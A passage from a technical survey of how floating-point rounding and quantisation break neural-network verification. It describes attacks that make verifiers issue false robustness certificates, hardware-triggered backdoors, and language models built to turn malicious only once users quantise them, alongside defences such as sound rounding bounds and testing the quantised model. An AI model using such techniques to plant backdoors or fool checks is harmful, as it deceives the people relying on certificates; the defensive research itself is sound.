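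Szász and colleagues tried several well-known verifiers on these networks, and none passed every test. One network never misbehaved in any environment they tried, but they still count certifying it as a failure. This is fair because a typical certificate doesn't specify an environment. If some legitimate order of addition would break the property, good behaviour on today's machines doesn't guarantee good behaviour later, since a software update or a new GPU could change the order.

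### Why careful rounding does not help

Szász and colleagues prove that even verifiers that round their interval bounds outwards lack practical soundness, because bounds computed with one order of operations do not always contain the results computed with another.

The three-term sum is again enough to see why. Suppose the verifier uses 32-bit arithmetic and computes

2^24 − 2^24 + 1

from left to right. The large terms cancel exactly, the last addition is exact too, and the verifier gets the interval [1, 1]. No rounding took place, so there was nothing to round outwards. A deployed network that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gets 0, which is outside the interval.

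If the verifier uses the deployed network's order instead, the first sum falls between two representable numbers. Rounding down gives 2^24 and rounding up gives 2^24 + 2, so the final interval is [0, 2], which contains both possible results. Both of the verifier's intervals contain 1, the exact answer for the real-number network, but only this one also contains the deployed network's output.

There are far too many possible orders of addition for a verifier to try them all to find the lowest and highest results. Ten numbers can be added in pairs in 34,459,425 ways, and a neuron may have thousands of inputs. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard. If so, no efficient method could always find it, although a verifier could still use a looser bound that covers every order.

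### False certificates from a proven certifier

Murray's altered networks show that an attack does not need a switch. They had the same Lipschitz constants as the originals but much larger rounding errors, because Murray introduced large quantities that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in floating point. These errors are large compared with the small differences between class scores.

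The target was again the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. At the standard radius of 0.3, it still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images for the altered network, whose accuracy had fallen only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Murray refuted 24 of those certificates by finding another image within the radius that the 32-bit network classified differently. He also refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST, or 2.5% of those issued, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9%. These counts are minimums. The same search had refuted no certificates for the unaltered networks.

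The certifier never checks the size of the network's rounding errors, and using a larger Lipschitz constant would not fix this. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, while a Lipschitz constant only limits the change in output in proportion to the distance between the inputs.

The search found no counterexample to most of the altered networks' certificates, so this attack did much less damage than a switch. But the altered networks behaved almost normally on test images, and all the images that refuted certificates had ordinary whole-number pixel values.

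### How realistic is the threat?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier, then sells applicants advice on which small details to change to get their loans approved. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own records, but those records are unlikely to include the rare inputs that trigger the backdoor.

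A dishonest supplier that also runs the network may have little reason to exploit rounding, because it could get a harmless network certified and then run a different one. Exploiting rounding becomes useful when the customer checks that the certified weights are the ones in use, or runs the network on its own machines. The attack also requires a customer who relies on certificates, and few do so far.

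Hardware-dependent behaviour can be built into standard networks as well as toy ones. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) tampered with three standard ImageNet classifiers so that a chosen image would get different classes on different Nvidia GPUs. They imagine an attacker who uploads a model to a public platform, knowing that the victim develops on one kind of GPU and runs the product on another. If someone investigated a misclassified image on the development machine, the model would classify it correctly.

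In 32-bit arithmetic, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on average for each GPU and model, except that an A100 GPU and a virtualised A100 produced identical bits for one of the models, leaving the attacker no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack worked more than half the time for up to four chosen images in one model, but became ineffective beyond that.

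Möller and colleagues did not try to fool a verifier, and their attack would probably do so poorly. It leaves the chosen image with two classes almost tied, and a sound verifier would not certify such an image at any useful radius. Their results are evidence that an attacker can exploit differences between GPUs in full-sized models, but they do not show that such models can carry false certificates.

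The attack is also easy to remove. A single step of further training on clean data left 5.98% of the backdoors working in one model, 0.34% in another and none in the third. Changing the batch size was an unreliable defence, and switching to lower precision left between 10% and 25% of the backdoors working. As with Zombori and colleagues' perturbations, the effective remedy is to change the weights slightly. A customer who changes the weights of a certified network has to run the verifier again, since the certificate covers only the original weights.

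### What would an inspection catch?

Zombori and colleagues call their simplest attack network "painfully obvious" because its weights are so large. They also built versions with a more ordinary-looking spread of weights, which fooled MIPVerify almost as reliably. Checking for unusually large weights will therefore catch crude attacks but can miss more careful ones.

Testing catches some of the remaining cases. Running a few dozen ordinary images in the production environment would expose the classifier that scores 0.11%. Zombori and colleagues tried two standard programs that search for adversarial examples on their MNIST network with the trigger. One succeeded on more than 30% of the images and the other on more than 90%, although the complete verifier had missed the trigger on every image, so it is worth running such a search even on a certified network. But with a more elaborate trigger,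 both programs' success rates fell below 3%, the same as on the original network.

Inspection has proven limits in detecting backdoors in general. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient test, even one that can examine all the weights and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a class of deep networks with certain architectural constraints, even a test with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish a backdoored network from one without a backdoor.

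These backdoors respond to special inputs and do not depend on rounding, so they are already present in the real-number network. A theoretically sound verifier cannot certify that such a network is robust where it is not. At worst, it returns "unknown", perhaps for networks without backdoors too. A backdoor that works through rounding is more dangerous in this respect, because a verifier can certify the backdoored network even when its analysis of the real-number version is correct.

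Rounding attacks may be easier to detect, though. A rounding error can have a large effect only if the intermediate values are very large, as the formula for the error of a sum implies, or if later layers amplify it strongly. An attacker can disguise individual weights, but a program that tracks the size of the intermediate values and the amplification can still bound the total error. Murray built a certifier that does this for networks like the ones he had altered. At the standard radii, it certified none of the test images for any of his three altered networks.

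## Can a verifier account for the arithmetic the network will run on?

A verifier can account for rounding in small networks that run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, provided the chip rounds every operation as the floating-point standard requires. On most of the networks tested so far, the best method certifies nearly as many inputs as one that ignores rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic it certifies no inputs, which is a problem because AI chips are increasingly designed for formats of 16 bits or fewer.

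Most verifiers do not try to account for the arithmetic the network will run on. Murray lists even α,β-CROWN among the many tools that assume real-number arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

### Copying the network's arithmetic

The most direct remedy is to propagate outward-rounded intervals using the network's own number format and order of operations. This works because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If an operation's inputs lie inside their intervals, its exact result lies between the exact bounds computed from those intervals, so the network's rounded result lies between the outward-rounded bounds. The same argument applies to each later operation through to the output.

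The catch is that the verifier has to know the order. A bound that holds for every order would avoid the problem.

### A bound for every order of addition

Such a bound follows from the standard error model, in which each operation returns the exact result times (1 + δ), with |δ| at most the unit roundoff u. Multiplications and divisions with results very close to zero need an additional absolute error term, at most 2^−150 in 32-bit arithmetic.

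A neuron mostly computes a dot product, w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where the w are weights and the z are inputs. With three terms added from left to right, the computer returns

((w₁z₁(1 + δ₁) + w₂z₂(1 + δ₂))(1 + δ₄) + w₃z₃(1 + δ₃))(1 + δ₅)

The first product picks up three error factors: one from its own multiplication and one from each addition it passes through. With n terms, no product can pass through more than n − 1 additions, so none picks up more than n factors. Together, n factors differ from 1 by at most

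γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

which is about n·u when n·u is small. Adding up the errors of all the terms gives

|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ · (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|)

For 1,000 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, γₙ is about 6 × 10^−5. If every product has size 1, the sizes add up to 1,000 and the error is at most 0.06. That is negligible if all the products are positive and the result is 1,000, but it could be more than half the result if positive and negative products cancel to leave 0.1. In 16-bit arithmetic, where u is 2^−11, γₙ is about 0.63 and the bound is of little use.

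The derivation doesn't depend on the order of the additions, so the bound holds for every order. The earlier example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, has two additions and no multiplications, so the error is at most about 2u · (2^25 + 1), or 4. The exact answer is 1, so every order must give a result between about −3 and 5, and the two possible results, 0 and 1, are both in that range. The interval is wide, but it comes from a single formula, without a search for the worst order.

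### From one sum to a whole network

Murray extends this bound to entire networks and combines it with Lipschitz certification. Since no Lipschitz constant can account for the rounding errors, his method keeps the constant L of the real-number network and bounds those errors separately. The error bound must hold for every input within radius ε of the original input x, because any of them could break the guarantee.

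The calculation goes through the network layer by layer. It uses the spectral norm ‖W‖ of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

1. Bound the size of the values. The input has length at most r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε. A layer can stretch its input by at most ‖W‖ and then adds a bias b, so the values leaving layer i have length at most rᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖ · rᵢ₋₁ + ‖bᵢ‖. A ReLU never increases this length.
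2. Bound the accumulated rounding error. The input is exact, so D₀ = 0. After that,

   Dᵢ = (‖Wᵢ‖ + κ‖|Wᵢ|‖) · Dᵢ₋₁ + κ‖|Wᵢ|‖ · rᵢ₋₁ + u‖bᵢ‖

   plus a minute allowance for results near zero. The first term is the old error, stretched by the layer, and the rest is new error. The matrix |W| is W with its minus signs removed, since rounding errors depend on the sizes of the products and not on their signs. The factor κ = γₙ + u(1 + γₙ) is slightly larger than γₙ because adding the bias rounds the result once more.
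3. Rule out overflow. The error model fails if a result exceeds the largest number the format can hold, about 3.4 × 10^38 in 32 bits. At each layer, the method checks that neither a single product nor a whole sum can get that large, even with rounding errors included. This check uses the error bound from the layer before, so the method alternates between steps 2 and 3.
4. Check the margin. For every competing class, the computed margin at x must exceed

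   L·ε + E_x + E_ball

   where E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within the radius.

Both error terms are needed because the Lipschitz constant applies only to exact margins. Subtracting E_x from the computed margin at x gives a lower bound on the exact margin there. Subtracting L·ε then gives a lower bound on the exact margin at any other input in the ball, and subtracting E_ball gives a lower bound on the computed margin at that input. If this final bound is positive, the deployed network gives the same answer throughout the ball.

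To see how errors build up, suppose a layer with 1,000 inputs and no bias has ‖W‖ = 2 and ‖|W|‖ = 5, and its input has length at most 10 and an existing error of 0.001. The layer increases that error to about 0.002 and adds about 6 × 10^−5 × 5 × 10 = 0.003 of its own, for a total of about 0.005. If, at the end of the network, L = 10, ε = 0.3 and both error terms are 0.1, the margin has to exceed 3.2, compared with 3 in the ordinary test.

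The method also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found for the three ordinary networks and their altered versions.

All of this depends on never underestimating a spectral norm. Tobler and colleagues computed upper bounds using exact fractions, which takes tens of hours for the first layer of their CIFAR-10 network. Murray's program does the most demanding calculations in 64-bit arithmetic while tracking its own rounding errors, and it processes the whole network in 19.5 seconds.

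Both programs repeatedly multiply a matrix by its own transpose, which squares the spectral norm each time. After 12 rounds, they compute a crude upper bound on the resulting matrix's spectral norm and take the square root 12 times. This undoes the squaring and also shrinks the bound's error. For example, an overestimate by a factor of 16 shrinks to a factor of about 1.0007.

### What it costs

As far as Murray knows, ERAN is the only other public verifier that accounts for floating-point execution and works on networks of this size. Its GPUPoly component uses bound propagation and widens its intervals at every product to allow for the network's rounding. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and each tool certifies, first ignoring rounding and then for 32-bit execution. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits.

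| Network | Murray, rounding ignored | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

Murray's tool also took only 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while GPUPoly took 92 to 547 on a data-centre GPU.

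The comparison favours GPUPoly in some ways. GPUPoly had to certify a smaller region around each image, and Murray modified it so that it undercounts the 32-bit rounding errors. GPUPoly's own 32-bit mode achieved 90.46% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on the other four networks. But the networks were all trained for Lipschitz certification, which presumably suits Murray's method. It is safest to compare each tool's two columns with each other. GPUPoly's allowances for rounding compound through the network's depth and width during the analysis, while Murray's method adds its allowance to the margin at the end.

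Murray's 32-bit figures rely on measurements made before deployment. The worst-case bounds assume that every layer stretches its input as much as it can, which rarely happens. An engineer can run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how large the values get at x and how far the 32-bit values differ from the 64-bit ones. The method adds an allowance for the 64-bit run's own errors and for the other inputs in the ball, so the result is still a proof. Without these measurements, the CIFAR-10 figure is 16.96%.

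The loss is larger on CIFAR-10 because of its inputs rather than its network. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 0.36 points. CIFAR-10 images have more pixel values, which makes rounding errors larger, and the certified radius is smaller, which makes L·ε smaller. On average, the allowance for rounding is slightly larger than L·ε on CIFAR-10 but only 8% of L·ε on the EMNIST network.

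Larger networks also lose more certified inputs. On a physics dataset called HIGGS, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised this loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, though it was at most 1.4 points when measurement was used. These networks are still tiny by current standards.

The number format matters more than any of this. In 64-bit arithmetic, both tools certify exactly as many images as when they ignore rounding, so anyone who can accept slower arithmetic can have the guarantee with almost no other drawback. Neither tool certifies any images in 16-bit arithmetic. For the CIFAR-10 network's first layer, which has 3,072 inputs, n·u is 1.5 at that precision, which makes the bound useless.

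### How far can the verifier itself be trusted?

Murray proved his theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by machine. The certifier that produced the results is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python, and nobody has proved that it implements the theory correctly. Its real-arithmetic core exactly reproduces the reference outputs of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier, which is some evidence that the implementation is correct. The Rocq proof covers only left-to-right addition, so the claim about every order of addition relies on a textbook theorem.

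Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout, including for the proofs and the Python code. This hardly matters for the proofs, because Rocq checks them no matter who wrote them. A human only has to read the definitions, axioms and theorem statements, which Murray did. The Python code has no comparable check.

Another option is to check each answer instead of proving the verifier correct. A verifier based on linear programming rules out counterexamples by finding a contradiction among its constraints, which it can record as a proof. From x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 3, for example, adding the first two constraints gives x + y ≤ 2, which contradicts the third. The proof lists the constraints to add and the number to multiply each one by. With ReLUs, it becomes a tree with one such list for each combination of on and off cases. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, can produce such proofs, and a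 small checker written in the theorem prover Imandra can confirm them using exact arithmetic.

A check like this would stop the attack on MIPVerify, whose solver lost a small term to rounding, because a false statement has no valid proof. But the proof is still about the real-number network, so the check would not catch a network that misbehaves only when deployed.

Checkable proofs look more valuable as verifiers become quicker to write. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, took two months to build with Claude Code. Eight of the 13 tools gave incorrect results, including the winner, which gave one, but Vibecheck gave none. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require a proof with every "true" answer.

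### Verifying the program

A more ambitious approach is to verify the C code that implements the network. The source code fixes the number format and the order of operations, and general-purpose software verifiers can already model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit.

A verifier that accounts for floating-point arithmetic can find errors that a mathematical description hides. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which computes x/(1 + |x|). It often replaces sigmoids, S-shaped functions that take longer to compute. In real arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

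Manino and colleagues built 912 verification tasks from C code, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and ran eight software verifiers on them. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, they answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest.

CBMC gave the most correct answers, with 371 right and 121 wrong. ESBMC got 162 right and none wrong. All of CBMC's wrong answers were false alarms about safe code, which are less serious than declaring unsafe code safe. Of the eight tools, only PeSCo made that mistake, and it did so ten times.

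On average, the tools solved 42% of the tasks about single layers, which had only 2 to 10 inputs, but less than 10% of the tasks in each category of whole networks. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 tasks about small networks trained to control vehicles and similar systems, and the other seven tools solved none.

Progress has been uneven. Manino and colleagues, who also help develop the verifier ESBMC, found that its 2025 version solved 231 tasks in their benchmark but got ten wrong, while its 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong. An earlier release of the benchmark had exposed a serious bug in ESBMC, after which its wrong answers fell from 295 to zero. This is a good reason to test verifiers on problems with known answers.

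### Putting the arithmetic inside the proof

Two projects from 2026 aim to build networks and their arithmetic inside Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lets a user define a network once and then interpret the definition with real numbers for theorems, intervals for bounds, or a bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic. It proves that each core operation in the bit-level model returns the exact result rounded once, as long as nothing overflows. The real-number network and the 32-bit network come from the same definition, so no converter can introduce a discrepancy between them.

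So far, TorchLean's approach is much weaker and slower than ordinary tools. Its checks inside Lean proved robustness in six of 30 MNIST cases, while an external program without such checks proved it in 13. Even those six used Lean's fast built-in floating point, which cannot be reasoned about in Lean's logic. With the bit-level model, one stage of designing a small neural controller took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. TorchLean can use GPU kernels for speed, but it assumes they are correct.

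*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) presents a library of individual arithmetic operations for standard and custom number formats, with proofs that its fast routines return exactly the specified result on every input. An independent test suite found no differences in more than 102 million evaluations. Because the routines are software, the proofs do not cover a GPU's arithmetic units.

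FloatLib also shows how precise a specification has to be. Many processors offer a fused multiply-add, which computes a·x + b and rounds once instead of twice. In a 24-bit format with 16 bits of precision, take a = 1 + 2^−9, x = 1 − 2^−9 and b = −1. The exact product a·x is 1 − 2^−18. The fused operation adds b before rounding and returns −2^−18, whereas separate multiplication and addition round the product to 1 first and return 0.

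The dot-product bound holds whether or not the processor fuses operations, because fusing only removes a rounding. But a proof about the exact bits of a C program may no longer apply if the processor fuses operations that the proof treats separately.

### What counts as a counterexample?

Rounding also makes verifiers harder to judge, because a counterexample may exist in one tool's arithmetic and not in another's. The verification competition used to allow for this by accepting counterexamples that broke the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance.

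Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing a tolerance on the input changed the problem. Suppose the network is f(x) = x and the property is that f(x) ≤ 1 for every x between 0 and 1. The property is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.0001 counts as a valid input, and its output is above 1. One verifier could therefore prove the property while another reported a counterexample, and both would be right under the rules.

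In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They ran each proposed counterexample on a CPU in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running networks. If the output broke the property without any tolerance, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had declared the property true lost 150 points, while a right answer earned 10. If the output only came within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had declared the property true.

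Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so the validity of a counterexample very close to the boundary can still depend on the details of execution. Fixing the software version makes the verdict reproducible, but a different version could produce a different verdict. A verifier could even prove something true about the real-number network and lose points because rounding in the reference run gave the opposite result. In those borderline cases, the competition tests practical soundness in one environment, although most competing tools aim only for theoretical soundness.

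### What these methods still assume

Murray's guarantee requires every operation to follow the standard model, but common machine-learning software does not always do so. He found that TensorFlow replaces 32-bit and 64-bit results very close to zero with zero, and offers no supported way to turn this off. A slightly larger error allowance accounts for this, though he has not yet machine-checked that part of the theory.

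The method also requires activation functions that add no rounding error of their own. ReLU adds none, but sigmoid, tanh and the exponentials in a transformer's attention layers do. Murray expects each new source of rounding to add one more term to the bound, but nobody has yet extended the bound this way for a language model.

The theory also doesn't cover fused operators, hardware-specific kernels or reduced-precision accelerators. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits, which loses much less accuracy than doing everything in 16 bits. Error bounds for this kind of arithmetic exist, and Murray suggests that using them could make certification possible at low precision. For now, his certificates apply only if the chip correctly performs the operations in the proof, in the stated format.

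## Does the property survive conversion to fewer bits?

Converting a network to 8-bit integers can break a proved property on particular inputs, even though most of the network's answers stay the same. Accuracy tests may not reveal this. Researchers can restore a guarantee by verifying the converted network itself or by proving a limit on how far its outputs can differ from the original's. So far, both approaches work only for small networks.

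### Scale, round, clip

Quantisation saves memory and energy by replacing a network's numbers with small integers. It is standard on phones and embedded devices. Tesla designed its Autopilot hardware to run 8-bit networks, as Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) mention in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*.

The usual rule turns a real number x into an integer q:

q = clip(round(x / s) + z)

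The scale s is the step between neighbouring values, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for 0. Clipping replaces any value outside the available range, such as 0 to 255 for 8 bits, with the nearest end of the range. To convert an integer q back, the program computes s · (q − z).

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) gives an example with step size s = 0.1 and z = 10. The number 3.75 becomes 48, which converts back to 3.8, an error of 0.05. The error from rounding is never more than half a step. But the number 30 would become 310, which is clipped to 255 and converts back to 24.5, an error of 5.5. A larger step would avoid the clipping but make the rounding coarser. One advantage of the fixed range is that a flipped memory bit cannot push a weight outside it.

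Rounding to 8 bits can change a number by up to half a step, or about 0.2% of the range, whereas rounding in 32-bit floating point changes it by at most about 0.000006% of its value. The 8-bit error can erase a thin margin between two scores. With a step of 0.01, scores of 0.504 and 0.496 both become 0.50, and the winner depends on how the program breaks ties. Some schemes leave the final scores in floating point, but rounding in the earlier layers still shifts them.

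### Exact sums, rounded results

Integer arithmetic removes the problem of the order of summation. Adding integers involves no rounding, so every order gives the same total, provided that the total fits in the register that holds it. According to Henzinger and colleagues, a sum of n products of k-bit numbers needs at most

2k + log₂(n) + 1

bits. For 1,000 products of 8-bit numbers, that is 27 bits. The usual 32-bit register is wide enough for 32,768 products. In a narrower register, the total might overflow and wrap around from a large positive number to a negative one. Verifiers often rule this out by assuming that the register is wide enough, and their proofs then don't apply to a chip where it isn't.

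The program has to turn the total back into a small integer before the next layer can use it. It multiplies the total by a rescaling factor, which is rarely a whole number, then rounds and clips the result. Every layer therefore still has a rounding step, and the rounding rule varies. Rounding 2.7 and −2.7 to the nearest integer gives 3 and −3, rounding towards zero gives 2 and −2, and rounding down gives 2 and −3. All three rules appear in the research on verifying quantised networks, and a proof for one rule may not hold for another. Quantising a trained network also typically involves more than rounding its weights, such as rescaling them first (*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, 2026), so a verifier has to model the whole procedure.

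Some quantised networks don't add integers. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's implementation quantises the weights and inputs but adds the products in 32-bit floating point, so the order of addition can affect the result.

### More bits are not always safer

Using more bits does not always make a network safer, because rounding can move a value in either direction. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) was the first paper to show this.

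Suppose a network picks class A whenever some value exceeds 0.3, and the exact value is 0.3125. That value rounds to 0.375 with three binary digits after the point, to 0.25 with two, and to 0.5 with one, so the network picks A with one or three digits but not with two. Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network whose robustness follows the same pattern. Its three-digit version computes the same values as the real-number network, so a correct robustness proof for the real-number network would not hold for the two-digit version.

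They then looked for the effect in a trained MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, which they quantised to between 6 and 10 bits. For 244 test images, they determined exactly whether a change of one or two grey levels per pixel could produce a wrong answer. The last two columns of the table show where a proof about the real-number network would have led to the wrong conclusion.

| Bits | Correct | Correct and robust | Robust only before quantisation | Robust only after quantisation |
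|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 6-bit network misclassified 26.6% of the unmodified images, so much of the damage at 6 bits is ordinary inaccuracy that a test would reveal. At 9 and 10 bits, the conclusions differed for only one image in each direction. The share of robust images never fell as the number of bits grew, but some individual images were robust at 7 bits and open to attack at 9 and 10.

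Accuracy tests revealed much less in another experiment, which used a network that predicts students' maths scores. Giacobbe and colleagues computed the largest possible difference between its predictions for two students who differ only in gender. The difference was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits, 17 points at 7 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout, so someone who checked only the error would not have noticed that the network had become less fair.

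### Verifying the quantised network directly

Quantisation makes exact verification harder. An ordinary ReLU has only two cases, but an 8-bit ReLU is a staircase with 256 steps.

Giacobbe and colleagues dealt with this by describing the integer operations bit by bit in a formula for an SMT solver. The median time per image roughly doubled with each added bit, from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost nine hours at 10 bits.

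Henzinger and colleagues shortened the formulas, mainly by using intervals to rule out cases that could never occur. On a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters, they settled all 99 images they checked at a radius of one grey level, but only 54 of 97 at a radius of four.

Verifying quantised networks is provably PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe makes it much harder than the NP-complete problem of verifying real-number networks. However, the proof uses extremely large bit widths and a richer language for properties than most applications need, so it doesn't show that checking the robustness of an 8-bit network is this hard.

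Integer programming has been faster than the bit-by-bit methods. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) translates the shifts, rounding and clipping into linear constraints with whole-number variables, and was about ten times faster in most cases. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models the quantisation scheme that PyTorch uses. Its tool first tries to settle a case with quick interval bounds or a search for counterexamples, and sends only the remaining cases to the integer-programming solver.

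The largest network tested had two hidden layers of 512 neurons each, or about 670,000 parameters. With 30 minutes per image, the tool proved robustness for 88 of 100 MNIST images at a radius of 4 and left 11 undecided. At a radius of 8, it proved robustness for only 16 and left 82 undecided.

Huang and colleagues also compared four networks with their quantised versions and found that the quantised versions resisted attack better at large radii. But they counted undecided cases as resistance, and the quantised networks had more undecided cases, so the advantage may not be real.

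Both integer-programming tools rely on Gurobi, which calculates in floating point and is one of the solvers that Zombori and colleagues fooled. Solvers that work bit by bit are slower but avoid this weakness.

### Bounding the difference

If a property has already been proven for the original network, it may be easier to show that quantisation changes the scores too little to break it. Suppose no score changes by more than δ on any input in the region. One score could fall by δ while a competing score rises by δ, so the margin between them can shrink by at most 2δ. Any property that the original network satisfies with a margin above 2δ therefore survives.

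A verifier can find such a limit by following the difference between matching neurons in the two networks, layer by layer. In a 4-bit example from Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, quantisation lowers the first of two scores by at most 0.14 and raises the second by at most 0.06. If the first score was ahead by more than 0.20, it stays ahead. Bounding each network separately would usually give a much looser limit, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input.

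*QEBVerif* (2022) presents a tool for verifying such error bounds, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) approaches the same problem with zonotopes, a family of convex shapes that can represent errors shared between neurons. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) looks for the lowest precision at which the same class still has the highest score, rather than bounding the change in the scores.

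Zhang, Zhou and Saab (2022), in *Post-training Quantization for Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, proved that the relative squared error from quantising a single-layer network shrinks as the number of weights grows, for a range of input distributions. This helps predict typical performance, but it does not limit the error for every input in a region.

### Falling back to more bits

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's system, CoMPAQt, checks at run time whether quantisation could have changed an answer. Before deployment, it computes for each class c an upper limit on the margin by which the quantised network can choose c when the original network would choose another class. If the quantised network chooses c by a larger margin, the original must choose c too. Otherwise, CoMPAQt tries a version with more bits and, if necessary, runs the original.

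For example, the thresholds for a class might be 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits. If the 8-bit network chooses that class with a margin of 2, its answer is not safe to use. The margin at 12 bits would probably be below 5 too, so the system skips the 12-bit network and runs the 16-bit one.

CoMPAQt's final answer matches the original network's for every possible input. Any property proved about the original's classifications, including robustness, therefore carries over. But CoMPAQt extends MIPVerify and treats the original as a real-number network, so the floating-point problems remain.

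The 8-bit networks in the study agreed with the originals on 96.8% to 99.8% of test inputs without any correction. But the thresholds could guarantee agreement for only 54.7% of test inputs on average, and for at most 15% on MNIST, so the system often had to use more bits. Even so, multiplication took an estimated 3.8 times less computation on average than in the original networks. This estimate is based on bit widths, not measurements on a chip. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons or a few small convolutional layers, and computing each threshold took up to an hour and a half.

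Rare disagreements can matter more when a network controls something. In an aircraft, for example, one changed advisory alters the position and therefore all the later inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 aircraft encounters with small networks trained to reproduce ACAS Xu. With CoMPAQt, the aircraft always followed the same path as with the original network, while the uncorrected networks sometimes left it even at 16 bits. In one encounter, the 4-bit networks brought the two aircraft within 500 feet of each other, while the 8-bit networks also took a different path but kept a safe distance.

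The average path differences were 72,104 feet at 8 bits and 1,295,527 feet at 4 bits. These are probably totals over all the time steps, because the simulations lasted only five minutes and the 4-bit paths would otherwise have separated at nearly 3,000 miles an hour.

### Models that change once quantised

No such proofs exist for whole language models, so anyone who wants to know whether one is safe has to test it. If they test it at full precision and then quantise it, the quantised model may behave quite differently from the one they tested.

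*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described how a downloaded pre-trained model can work normally until the user quantises it, and then become useless or acquire a backdoor. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated the threat with language models that appeared harmless at full precision and behaved maliciously once quantised. Szász and colleagues needed specially built sums to make networks switch behaviour with the floating-point format, but here the coarseness of quantisation is enough. Many different full-precision models round to the same quantised model, so a harmless model can have the same quantised version as a harmful one.

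The attack exploits the way people use open models. They download a model from a public platform such as Hugging Face and quantise it to fit on their own machine. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) considers three common quantisation formats, one with 8-bit integers and two with 4 bits. The attacker has no control over the model after uploading it, but the user's own conversion activates the harmful behaviour.

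Tests on the platform would normally examine the full-precision model, which is harmless. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* therefore calls for security checks on the quantised model as well. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the attack's success depends on both the model and the quantisation method, so passing a test in one format is weak evidence that the model would pass in another. The most direct defence is to test the exact quantised model that will run, although a test can miss a rare trigger, as with other backdoors.

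## Do compilers and inference software preserve the property?

Compilers and inference software usually preserve a network's answers, but nothing guarantees that they preserve a proved property. Most rewrites change the scores only by tiny rounding errors, so the property can still hold if the proof left a large enough margin. Bugs are more dangerous because they can change an output by any amount without an error message. Google's engineers have recently fixed more than 140 bugs in a single compiler, most of which gave no error message.

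### The implementation gap

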